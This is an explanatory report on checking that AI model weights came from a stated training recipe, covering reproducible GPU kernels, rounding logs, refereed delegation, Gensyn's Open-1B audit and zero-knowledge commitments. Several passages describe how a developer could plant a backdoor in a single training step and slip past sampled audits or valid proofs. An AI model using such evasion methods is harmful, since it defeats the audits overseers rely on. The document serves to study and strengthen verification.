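One way around this is to avoid the 16-bit units. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which converts 16-bit weights to FP32 and adds the products with standard fused multiply-adds, in an order that depends only on the matrix dimensions. Its linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix, produced bit-for-bit identical outputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The tests covered text generation, not training.

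Another way is to use whole numbers, which chips can add without rounding. Donaghy and colleagues describe a newer version of RepOps that trains with 8-bit whole numbers in the Tensor Cores. It also fixes the order in which several GPUs combine their partial sums. But its matrix multiplications on Tensor Cores are several times slower than PyTorch's in BF16.

### Recording how the first chip rounded

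*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has both the company that trains the model and the auditor who checks it calculate each layer's output in FP64 and then round it to FP32, without requiring them to add numbers in the same order. A different order of addition changes an FP64 result only around the sixteenth significant digit. FP32 keeps about seven digits, so the rounding should remove most of these differences, though not necessarily all.

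It removes nearly all of them. To show what can go wrong, Srivastava and colleagues use a smaller example in which a chip adds three numbers in FP32 and rounds the total to FP16. The table gives their results in decimal.

| Numbers | Order of addition | Total in FP32 | Total in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | As listed | 0.200000003 | 0.19995 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | Last two swapped | 0.200000018 | 0.19995 |
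| 10.02, 13.162813, 0.2 | As listed | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| 10.02, 13.162813, 0.2 | Last two swapped | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The last two totals lie between the adjacent FP16 numbers 23.375 and 23.390625, whose midpoint is 23.3828125. One total is just above the midpoint, so the chip rounds it up. The other is exactly at the midpoint, so the chip rounds it down under the rule for ties. Rounding to FP16 makes the difference between the totals about 8,000 times as large as it was in FP32.

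A training step involves many millions of roundings, so now and then two chips end up on opposite sides of a halfway point. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded from FP64 to FP32 without any correction, the weights on different GPUs still drifted apart. They solved this with a log:

1. The trainer rounds each number in a layer's output to FP32 and records "up", "down" or "ignore".
2. The auditor repeats the calculation in FP64 on her own GPU and rounds the result.
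3. If she rounded up where the log has "down", she takes the next FP32 number below instead. If she rounded down where the log has "up", she takes the next one above.

The "ignore" entry is for values very close to an FP32 number. For simplicity, suppose that FP32 could hold only whole numbers. If the trainer gets 1.0000001 and the auditor gets 0.9999999, both reach 1, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. If the trainer logged "down", the auditor would wrongly change her 1 to 0. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" unless the value is further than a threshold from the rounded number. Srivastava and colleagues found that a threshold of a quarter of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers was enough for common operations. Higher thresholds also worked for some kinds of layer, and they make the log easier to compress.

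They tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 passes through CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on a collection of Shakespeare's writing. In every pairing, the auditor ended up with exactly the trainer's weights.

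The researchers also had to make random numbers match across GPUs. With the same seed, PyTorch gave the same random numbers on five types of GPU only if the program asked for at most 40,960 at a time. Above that, an older card gave different numbers, and from 69,633 on, so did the RTX 2080 Ti. They avoided the problem by generating larger sets in pieces of up to 40,960.

The auditor needed about 25 corrections per training step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. But the trainer can't tell in advance which roundings will differ on another chip, so it has to log all of them. At one byte per entry, the log for a single step came to 456 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 92 for GPT-2. An entry has only three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte ($3^5 = 243$ combinations, and a byte can hold 256). With further compression, the logs shrank to 96 and 20 megabytes.

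Rounding to 26 bits instead of 32 reduced the logs slightly more, to 91 and 18 megabytes, and the auditor no longer needed any corrections. Long runs would probably still need some. Dropping six bits leaves 1/64 as many halfway points, so a step that needed 25 corrections would still need about 0.4 on average.

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a run without rounding or logging, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If that baseline run already used FP64, the slowdown relative to ordinary FP32 training is much larger, because cards such as the RTX 2080 Ti are far slower in FP64.

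The size of the log is a bigger obstacle. The log grows with the amount of data the layers output, which grows with the number of tokens. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens. Gensyn's run processed about 4.7 million per step, so its log would take up about 166 gigabytes per step and 13 petabytes for the whole run, even if its layers were as small as GPT-2's. Srivastava and colleagues call storage their main limitation, and they have not yet adapted the method to training on several GPUs.

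Arun and colleagues also criticise the size of the logs, but they attribute the 18 megabytes per step to the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, about 13 times as many as the model Srivastava and colleagues used. Their objection that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay within the digits that rounding removes is fair, because Srivastava and colleagues chose their threshold by experiment. The method also requires higher precision during training than in the finished weights, while developers have been moving to lower precision.

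A dishonest trainer could try different rounding choices and keep whichever resulting model suited it best. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves little room for cheating, because few values are close to a halfway point. Differences between GPUs also moved the weights much less than changing the order of the data did (a distance of 1.1 against 133.2). Their argument assumes that the auditor follows the log only for values near a halfway point. Their published correction rule doesn't include this check, so a careful auditor would have to add it.

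### Sums that never round

The order of additions doesn't affect the result if none of them round. Programmers can avoid rounding during the additions by using a very long register. According to Yang and colleagues, 2,098 bits are enough to add FP64 numbers exactly, and the program then rounds once at the end. But Rhyner and colleagues note that exact matrix multiplication of this kind can take up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication. Their method, CertiSum, relies on the fact that sums of 4-bit numbers often fit in an ordinary FP32 register without rounding.

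In the MXFP4 format, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, times a power of two shared by all 32 numbers in its block. Doubling the eight basic values gives whole numbers up to 12, so the product of any two MXFP4 numbers is a whole number up to 144, with a plus or minus sign, times a power of two.

FP32 can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, exactly. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the two rows of numbers to be multiplied, written as whole numbers in a common unit. If

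$$T = |a_1b_1| + |a_2b_2| + \dots + |a_Kb_K| < 2^{24},$$

then any partial sum, in any order, is a whole number smaller than $2^{24}$. The chip can store each of them exactly and never has to round. Different orders therefore give the same bits, and so do chips with different rounding rules, because the rules never come into play.

The condition uses absolute values because a small final total does not guarantee an exact result. In FP32, adding $2^{24}$ and 1 gives $2^{24}$, because $2^{24}+1$ does not fit. Subtracting $2^{24}$ then leaves 0 instead of 1. Rhyner and colleagues also require that the numbers are neither too large nor too small for FP32, and that the chip keeps at least 24 digits when it lines up the products. They have not proved that any particular chip does this, and say each one needs testing.

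The condition is easy to meet when all the blocks have the same scale, because even 4,096 products of the largest possible size add up to only 589,824. It is harder to meet when scales differ widely. If the unit for one block's products is 4,096 times as large as another's, 32 large products from that block can exceed the limit.

Calculating $T$ for every output would take about as much computation as the matrix multiplication itself, so CertiSum starts with an upper bound that needs less. For each row, it records the sum of the absolute values ($L$), the largest absolute value ($M$) and the sum of the squares ($Q$). It does this while converting the numbers to 4 bits, when it has to read them anyway. No $|b_k|$ is larger than $M_b$, so $T$ can't exceed $L_aM_b$. By the same reasoning, $T$ can't exceed $M_aL_b$. A third upper bound is $\sqrt{Q_aQ_b}$, and CertiSum uses the smallest of the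 three.

For example, if the rows are (12, 1, 3) and (2, 8, 1), the three bounds are 128, 132 and about 103, while $T$ is 35. The bounds are loose, but any bound below $2^{24}$ is enough to prove that the chip's own result is exact. Each check takes the same few operations regardless of row length.

If the bound is too high, CertiSum tries two tighter bounds that take more computation. If these fail too, it recalculates the output exactly, for example by adding short pieces that pass the test and combining them as whole numbers. In training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, 99.2 percent of matrix outputs needed no more than 24 bits. CertiSum sends attention and nearly all the products for weight gradients straight to exact kernels without checking them, and these kernels do 46 to 68 percent of the matrix work.

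When several GPUs share a sum, each keeps its part as an exact whole number, and the program rounds only after combining them all. Each block must also contain the same 32 numbers in every layout, since a different grouping would change the scales. CertiSum therefore assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix rather than on one GPU.

Everything else in the training step has to match on both chips as well, including the data, random choices and starting state. Rhyner and colleagues replaced some functions with shared lookup tables and used a correctly rounded exponential for the loss. Even averaging the loss over the tokens can cause a mismatch if each GPU divides its own part before the program combines the parts, because each part has then already been rounded.

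They compared CertiSum with the chip makers' own kernels by training Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. They did this on web pages and on source code, starting from the published weights. The losses from the makers' kernels differed between the two chips from the very first step. On web pages the median difference was 0.75 percent and the largest was 13.34 percent. On source code they were 1.19 and 20.10 percent. Yet on each chip, the makers' kernels gave the same losses with one GPU as with four, so agreement between layouts doesn't guarantee agreement between vendors. (This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rounding, since the two makers' kernels may also add in different orders.)

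With CertiSum, the losses matched bit for bit at all 200 steps, and the hashes of the final weights and the optimizer's state matched too. This held for one GPU and for four, but the four-GPU layout never split a sum between chips, so the experiment doesn't test whether AMD and NVIDIA chips also agree when several of them combine partial sums.

Rhyner and colleagues tested such layouts only on AMD chips. They changed the layout every 40 steps, from one GPU to four with data parallelism, then two with context parallelism, four with tensor parallelism and two with data parallelism. At each checkpoint, the weights and optimizer state matched those of a run that stayed on one GPU. An otherwise similar program without exact sums diverged at step 41, the first step after the layout changed.

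Compared with that program, CertiSum made training steps 11.8 to 60.5 percent slower with large inputs and 15.4 to 77.3 percent slower with small ones. All of these timings are from AMD chips. Because 4-bit arithmetic is fast, CertiSum was still up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 training with the large inputs, and up to 1.70 times as fast as PyTorch's deterministic mode in BF16. CertiSum's steps took 16 to 22 percent longer on source code than on web pages, mostly because of extra checks and exact calculations, while the other programs' times hardly changed.

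A developer can use CertiSum only if it trains in 4 bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect the design to work for the related 8-bit format too, but more sums would fail the test and need exact calculation.

### Enforcing the order in the compiler

In RepOps, programmers rewrite each kernel by hand. Yang and colleagues instead changed the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Triton usually assigns numbers to threads automatically. An automatic tuner may try hundreds of versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Because these versions can group the additions differently, choosing one for speed can change the bits of the result.

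The modified compiler always adds numbers in a balanced tree. Summing 4,096 numbers this way takes 12 rounds of pairwise additions, whereas adding them one at a time takes 4,095 steps. Threads can therefore work in parallel on a single sum, which RepOps's inner loop doesn't allow.

Fixing the tree also lets the compiler move numbers between threads without changing the result. Yang and colleagues used this to place each sum within one group of 32 threads where possible, which avoids a slow exchange between groups. On the H100, six of ten test kernels ran at least as fast as when the compiler could choose any order, and one ran 42 percent faster. On the newer GB300, only one kernel was faster, and the others ran at 57 to 99 percent of the unrestricted speed.

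For matrix multiplication, they copied cuBLAS's order of addition instead. On the larger multiplications, their kernels ran at 56 to 93 percent of cuBLAS's speed. They recovered much of the loss by including the next operation in the same kernel, which saved the time of starting a second one. The combined kernels ran at 95 to 168 percent of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel.

They also wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels will give the same bits, without running them. It reads each kernel's assembly code and reconstructs the tree of additions behind every output. Because $a + b$ and $b + a$ always round to the same result, it puts such pairs into a standard order before hashing the tree. If two kernels have the same hash, they should produce the same bits. In tests on 51,152 compiled kernels on the GB300, it never gave a false match. For complicated kernels,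 it often fails to match versions that do give the same bits. It sorted 2,720 versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although they produced only 266 different outputs. A tuner can use the program to search only among kernels that agree.

None of this shows that two types of chip will produce the same bits. Yang and colleagues argue that their description of a matrix multiplication doesn't depend on the machine, so two machines that follow it should get the same result. They did not test this, citing limited resources, and they did not measure the effect on a training run. Their description assumes that a Tensor Core adds its products exactly and rounds once, but direct measurements of the A100 and H100 contradict this. The H100 and Blackwell chips such as the GB200 may still produce the same bits, since their Tensor Cores seem to follow the same rules. The description also covers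 only the assembly code, and NVIDIA's tools can still regroup additions when they turn that into machine code.

### Beyond small experiments

| Method | How it makes the bits agree | Where it has matched | Reported cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps in 2025 (Arun and colleagues) | Fixed order of addition | Llama models on a processor and a GPU, in a demonstration | 67% to 374% more training time | FP32, one GPU |
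| Newer RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Fixed order, with 8-bit whole numbers in Tensor Cores | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of BF16 training, according to Rhyner and colleagues | Speed |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Auditor copies the trainer's rounding | Three NVIDIA GPUs | 1.2 to 1.4 times the time for the trainer, plus 18 to 96 MB of logs per step | Size of the logs, FP64, one GPU |
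| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Sums that never round before the end | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with large inputs | 4-bit training, 200 steps |
| Compiler enforcement (Yang and colleagues) | Fixed tree of additions | Different kernels on the same chip | 19 of 27 kernels within 10% of the unrestricted speed | No test of training or between chips |

Repeating a run on the same kind of cluster has much less overhead than any of these. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 percent for the deterministic mode of NVIDIA's Megatron Core, and DeepSeek reports using deterministic kernels throughout the training of a very large model. But an auditor would need the same chips in the same arrangement, and few auditors have such a cluster.

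The largest model that has matched on chips from two vendors has eight billion weights, and that experiment used at most four GPUs at a time. Gensyn's 1.61-billion-weight run used 48 GPUs and many more steps, but at several times the usual cost. The biggest developers train on thousands of chips, often with mixture-of-experts models, which Rhyner and colleagues did not test. With so many chips, the layout may have to change during the run when some fail. CertiSum handled such changes on AMD chips, but only among one, two and four GPUs.

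If a 4-bit training run normally took 90 days, CertiSum's overhead with large inputs would add 11 to 54 days on the same chips. A developer would also have to choose the method before training starts, because the original run has to use it too. If a run has already been done with ordinary kernels, an auditor with different hardware would have to emulate the original chips, and nobody has yet emulated a complete training run.

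## Can anyone check that a set of weights came from the stated recipe?

An auditor who can reproduce a training run bit for bit can check the recipe by repeating the whole run and comparing digests. This takes at least as much computing as the original run, and most developers train with kernels that cannot produce an exact match on other hardware. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that repeat only part of the training, divide the repetition among many people, or avoid it altogether.

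### Repeating some steps and allowing for rounding

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and shares them with a verifier, who also needs the data and settings. She loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one on her own machine, and compares her weights $\theta'$ with the trainer's weights $\theta$. She accepts the segment if

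$$\|\theta' - \theta\| \le \delta,$$

where the left side is the distance between the two lists of numbers and $\delta$ is a tolerance.

Training is not bitwise reproducible across different GPUs because they round differently, so a tolerance of $\delta = 0$ would reject nearly every honest trainer. The verifier has to set $\delta$ above the drift that rounding causes, which depends on the chips and on how many steps she repeats. Shorter segments drift less but require the trainer to store more checkpoints.

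A tolerance can still catch large departures from the recipe, such as training on entirely different data. But adding a few examples to the stated data would probably change the weights much less, perhaps by less than the tolerance.

According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, because the method assumes that honest training changes them a little at a time. Srivastava and colleagues report that later work found protocols of this kind could be forged.

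Proof-of-training-data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, is a method for checking the claimed data instead of the arithmetic. It assumes that a model briefly memorizes the examples it has just trained on. The verifier checks whether a checkpoint fits the data from the preceding steps unusually well. If the checkpoint doesn't, the trainer probably used other data. Rounding matters little because the verifier doesn't compare weights.

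This gives her evidence that the model saw the data the trainer listed, but much weaker evidence that it saw nothing else. Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor. They all work for Gensyn, as do most of Arun's team, and Gensyn is developing a competing approach, but the objection still seems right.

### Two trainers and a referee

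Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same training, and they return different weights. She can't afford to repeat the run herself, but she can find out which company is wrong by finding where their calculations first differ. This method is called refereed delegation, and the client can act as the referee. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it for ordinary programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in Verde.

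The referee first looks for the training step where the companies diverge. Take a run of 8,000 steps in which both companies save 20 checkpoints:

1. Each company has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee the 20 digests. The digests agree at step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. The new digests agree at step 3,440 and differ at step 3,460.
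3. Both repeat those 20 steps and hash every one. The digests agree at step 3,451 and differ at step 3,452.

The companies have now repeated 420 steps, or 5.25 percent of the run. For a longer run with more levels, the share approaches

$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{19} \approx 5.3\%.$$

With 100 checkpoints a level, it falls to about 1 percent, but the companies need more storage. For a model with eight billion weights in FP32, 20 checkpoints take up 640 gigabytes and 100 take up 3.2 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. Hashing every step from the start would avoid the repetition, but it takes time. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model that size on an Apple M3.

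Repeating a whole training step may take more computation than the referee can do, so she then looks for the single operation that caused the difference. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, which both companies list in the same order. For each operation, a company records what it does, where its inputs come from, and the digests of its inputs and outputs. In Verde, a checkpoint's digest is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a company can't change its records of a step after the referee has picked that step.

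The referee compares the two lists of records and stops at the first pair that differ. Depending on what differs, she does one of the following:

- If the companies performed different operations, she checks which one the client's model specifies.
- If they used different inputs, she checks where the input came from. A company can prove with a few digests from the Merkle tree that a given array of weights belongs to the checkpoint both companies agreed on. If the input came from an earlier operation, both companies have already agreed on that operation's output.
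- If they used the same inputs and got different outputs, she runs the operation herself.

Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces and look for the disputed one.

This works only if training is bitwise reproducible and at least one company is honest. Without reproducibility, two honest companies could get different results, and the referee's own calculation might match neither. If both companies cheat in the same way, their digests match and no dispute arises, but if they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result.

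The client also pays two companies for the same training. With the reproducible kernels of 2025, training a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100 took 67 percent longer than usual, so the two companies would use about 3.3 times the normal computing. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs, which they say take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved.

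Verde is better suited to a client who outsources training than to a developer who wants to keep its weights secret, because the second company needs the complete recipe and has the weights too once it finishes.

### Open-1B

A developer that publishes everything can let the public act as the second trainer. Gensyn did this in September 2026 with Open-1B, the 1.61-billion-weight model described earlier. It released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a digest for every step, and a program that repeats any step on ordinary hardware and compares the digests.

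For this to work, the auditor's machine has to do the same calculations on the same data as Gensyn's 48 GPUs. The RepOps kernels fix the order of addition inside each operation, and Gensyn had to fix three other things.

Every machine must generate the same random numbers. Ordinary generators keep a state that changes with each draw, and on a GPU the way a program divides its work determines which thread makes each draw. Gensyn's generator instead calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any machine can produce the 5,000th number without generating the previous 4,999. Anyone can therefore recreate the starting weights from the published seed, 42. The recipe also avoids dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training.

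The order of the data must not depend on the number of GPUs. The data are about 450 billion tokens from four public collections of web pages, educational pages, code and scientific text. One random sequence chooses which collection the next document comes from, and others shuffle the files in each collection and the documents in each file. The program joins the documents into one stream, cuts it into numbered windows, and only then assigns the windows to GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. For example, window 100 goes to GPU 4 in a cluster of 48, and to the only GPU in a single-GPU machine. The run used 400 billion tokens, so the model never saw a document twice.

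The GPUs must also combine their gradients in a fixed order. Each of the six servers adds up the gradients of its eight GPUs in numerical order. If $s_1$ to $s_6$ are the servers' totals, the cluster then calculates

$$\big((s_1+s_2)+(s_3+s_4)\big)+(s_5+s_6).$$

An auditor's machine does the work of each GPU in turn. It adds up the gradients in the same order and needs to keep only a few partial sums at any time. To take the average, an ordinary processor divides by six and rounds once, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, which can give a different last bit. Gensyn made every machine multiply so that the results would match.

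Each step's digest covers the data, gradients, weights and optimizer state. If the digest before a step is right and an auditor's replay of the step gives the published digest after it, the step followed the recipe. If auditors confirm the initial weights and every step, the final weights must have come from the recipe. Donaghy and colleagues say the run results in a single hash, which "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. The hash proves this only once people have repeated the steps, and until then it records only what Gensyn claims.

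A successful audit also doesn't establish what the data contain. Anyone can inspect Gensyn's data, but 450 billion tokens are too many for a person to read, and the audit would not detect a backdoor planted in one of the public collections.

### How many steps have outsiders checked?

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps people outside Gensyn have repeated, or how long a replay takes. The hash comparisons they report come from steps that Gensyn's own cluster repeated after restarts. Rhyner and colleagues note that nobody has reported a replay on a different number of devices than the original run used, which is what an auditor with one machine would do.

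Based on Gensyn's speed measurements, a single H100 would take roughly 15 minutes per step in the main phase and 880 days for the whole run, assuming it works as fast as each GPU did in a test on one server. Laptops would take much longer. In principle, about 900 volunteers with one H100 each could check the entire run in a day or two.

Checking one step can take longer than the step itself. To repeat step 12,345, an auditor needs the weights and optimizer state just before it, but Gensyn has published only their digest. She would have to start at the checkpoint from step 12,300 and work forward. So it makes sense to check whole intervals of 100 steps, each of which would take an H100 about a day in the main phase. If auditors checked only the step right after each checkpoint, they could cover at most about 1 percent of the run.

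Partial coverage is good at catching widespread cheating. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ steps are false and auditors check $n$ steps at random. The chance that they find at least one false step is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n.$$

Training Open-1B took 80,957 steps. If 1 percent of them were false, checking 300 would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud. If only one step were false, checking 300 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it, and auditors would have to check 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance.

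A dishonest developer could cheat in a single step of the run by replacing the weights with others that contain a backdoor, then train honestly from there. Every other step would replay correctly. Auditors could start with the intervals where the weights changed most, as in proof-of-learning, but a careful attacker would keep the change small. However, Gensyn can't withdraw what it has published, and a single mismatch that others can reproduce would be lasting evidence against it. This may deter cheating even if few people ever check.

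The auditors also depend on Gensyn's own software, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. The auditor runs the same kernels as the developer, so a fault in them would give both the same wrong result. Independently written kernels that add numbers in the same order would be a better test.

Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the result. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* says that the company builds auditable AI models and runs the website for markets where people bet on future events. An AI model whose calculations anyone can repeat decides who has won, and part of the trading fees goes towards buying back the project's own cryptocurrency token. Outsiders can use the published digests to test Gensyn's claims without trusting the company, but the digests are a safeguard only if someone runs the test.

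### What reproducibility cost Gensyn

To measure how much reproducibility slows training, Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with ordinary PyTorch in BF16. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second and, in brackets, how many times faster PyTorch was.

| Servers with eight H100s | Ordinary PyTorch | Open-1B without hashing | Open-1B with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
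| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 (6.8) | 40,000 (7.2) |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 (6.5) | 74,900 (7.1) |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 (5.8) | 132,700 (7.0) |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 (5.2) | 169,400 (6.7) |

Rhyner and colleagues' range of 5.2 to 6.8 times excludes hashing. But Gensyn hashed every step of the actual run. The hashing ran on ordinary processors and took about six seconds per step, regardless of the number of servers. With hashing included, ordinary PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast as Gensyn's program on six servers. At that speed, training Open-1B would have taken about four days instead of nearly 28.

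Gensyn plans to do the hashing on the GPUs, which should remove most of those six seconds, but the reproducible kernels would still be several times slower. The gap narrowed with more servers mainly because ordinary PyTorch lost more speed on the cluster's slow network. On a faster network, the gap might stay closer to 6.8.

Gensyn trained its model in 8-bit whole numbers because reproducible BF16 kernels were about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one server. The 8-bit numbers made training unstable at first. After about 2,000 steps of an early attempt, the gradients in the first layers grew to more than a thousand times what the developers normally allowed. The usual remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, but every auditor would then have to reproduce the random choices. The developers instead recalculated the scale of the 8-bit numbers at every step, which took about 2 percent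 more time.

By the end of training, the model's loss differed from the BF16 version's by about 0.2. Open-1B also trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this to the overhead and limited resources. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A developer competing on quality would find that gap hard to accept, although a method with less overhead, such as CertiSum, would make it smaller.

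### Proofs that need no replay

Replaying a training step requires the weights and the data, so a developer that keeps them secret can't let the public check its work this way. It could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else. Ideally, the proof would show that the secret weights resulted from running a stated algorithm on a particular dataset.

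Researchers have produced such proofs only for small models. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proof for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, took ten minutes for about a thousand weights, plus an hour of preparation. Kaizen, a system that proves training steps of neural networks, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years, for a model about 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Another system, ZKAudit, took about five and a half minutes per step for a model with 3.5 million weights.

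Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving something else. Although the name of their system refers to a "proof of training", it proves how well a finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and decides which values are acceptable. Both sides fix the model's architecture.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights, which binds it to them without revealing them.
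3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights give the claimed value.

The trainer must commit to the model before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The length of the training run doesn't affect how much computation the proof takes, because the proof covers one pass through the finished model.

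Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The trainer has to commit to the weights only once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. They calculated these times by timing each kind of operation separately on made-up inputs and adding up the results, with some costs estimated from measurements at other sizes. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. A thorough test would also need many texts. If each needed its own proof, a thousand would take 11 to 16 hours for one of the smaller models.

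The proof is also about a copy of the weights that the trainer has converted to whole numbers. This makes the arithmetic exact, so rounding can't cause a mismatch between the two sides. To draw conclusions about the model the company uses, an auditor would still need evidence that it is the same model.

The proof gives almost no evidence about the recipe, and Liang and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee a model's provenance. They cite experiments in which training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could use their method to confirm that a secret model reaches a loss of 0.99, but a model trained on different data, or copied from a competitor, could reach it too.

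The method could help an auditor find undisclosed training data, but only if she has a particular document in mind. She can then ask for the model's loss on that document, and an unusually low value suggests that the model has memorized it.

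## How can a developer commit to a model without revealing it?

An auditor who replays a training run has to see the weights. A developer that wants to keep them secret can instead publish a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. If a company publishes a commitment when a safety institute tests its model in March, it can't replace the model in June and still prove that its replies come from the model the institute tested.

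### Hiding and binding

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define a commitment scheme as an algorithm that takes a message $m$ and a random value $\rho$ and returns

$$C = \mathrm{Commit}(m;\, \rho).$$

The owner opens the commitment by revealing $m$ and $\rho$, and anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with $C$. The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same $C$ to two different messages, and hiding if $C$ reveals nothing about $m$.

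A SHA-256 digest of the weights is binding, because the developer would have to find a collision to pass off different weights as the original ones. Nobody can work back from 256 bits to a trillion unknown numbers, but anyone with a candidate copy of the weights can hash it and compare. If a company sold access to a freely downloadable model as its own, a published digest would reveal that. A buyer of stolen weights could use the same test to confirm that the thief had delivered the real ones.

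Publishing a separate digest for each part of a model reveals more than publishing one digest for the whole. If the small file that describes the architecture has its own digest, and there are a million plausible versions of that file, a laptop can hash them all within seconds and find the one that matches. If each layer has its own digest, and 70 of 80 stay the same from one release to the next, competitors can tell that the developer changed only ten layers.

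The usual remedy is to draw a random value of, say, 256 bits and hash it together with the weights:

$$C = H(\rho \,\|\, W).$$

Someone who guesses $W$ correctly can no longer confirm the guess without also guessing $\rho$, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. In a Merkle tree, every leaf needs its own random value. If all the leaves shared one, opening a single leaf would reveal it, and outsiders could then test guesses about the others.

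Two hiding commitments to the same weights look unrelated if they use different random values, so a company can't show that it kept the old model just by publishing a new commitment. For openly published weights, a plain digest is more useful because anyone can recompute it from the file.

### From the safety test to the deployed model

A developer and an auditor could use a commitment as follows:

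1. The developer finishes the model, draws $\rho$ and publishes $C$.
2. The auditor tests the model. If she may see the weights, the developer shows her $W$ and $\rho$, and she recalculates $C$. Otherwise, the developer proves that each test result came from the committed weights, or runs the tests on secure hardware that can vouch for them.
3. She publishes her findings together with $C$, and may sign both.
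4. The company starts serving the model.
5. When a customer or regulator asks about a particular reply, the company proves that it came from the weights behind $C$.

South, Camuto and colleagues built an early version of this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). They published test results with cryptographic proofs and a hash of the secret weights, so that users could check later replies against the same hash. Their models were small, ranging from linear regression to nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2. A language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

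The proposed solution to the slow proofs is to "predict, then prove". The company sends the reply at once, keeps a record of the calculation's inputs and outputs, and supplies the proof seconds or minutes later. It could also produce proofs only when a customer challenges a reply. As with random checks of training steps, a few hundred challenges would probably expose a company that often uses a cheaper model, but only if it can't predict which replies customers will challenge.

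The developer also has to decide how much of the test results to disclose. If it publishes a proof for every test question, everyone sees the model's answers, and a competitor could train a copy on them. It can instead prove only the overall score, but then an auditor can't look for patterns in the errors. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that works much better on white and male faces.

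### What a proof of inference leaves out

Inference means running a finished model on an input. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that there are some weights $W$ and some random value $\rho$ for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(W;\, \rho) = C \quad \text{and} \quad F(W, x) = y,$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $F$ is the exact calculation that the model performs. The customer knows $C$, $x$, $y$ and usually $F$, and she learns nothing else about $W$ or $\rho$.

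A valid proof doesn't show whether the weights are any good. A developer can commit to a model with a backdoor, and all its proofs will be valid. A valid proof also doesn't make the safety test sound, since the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. Luck and colleagues found that several published schemes for certifying models this way rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

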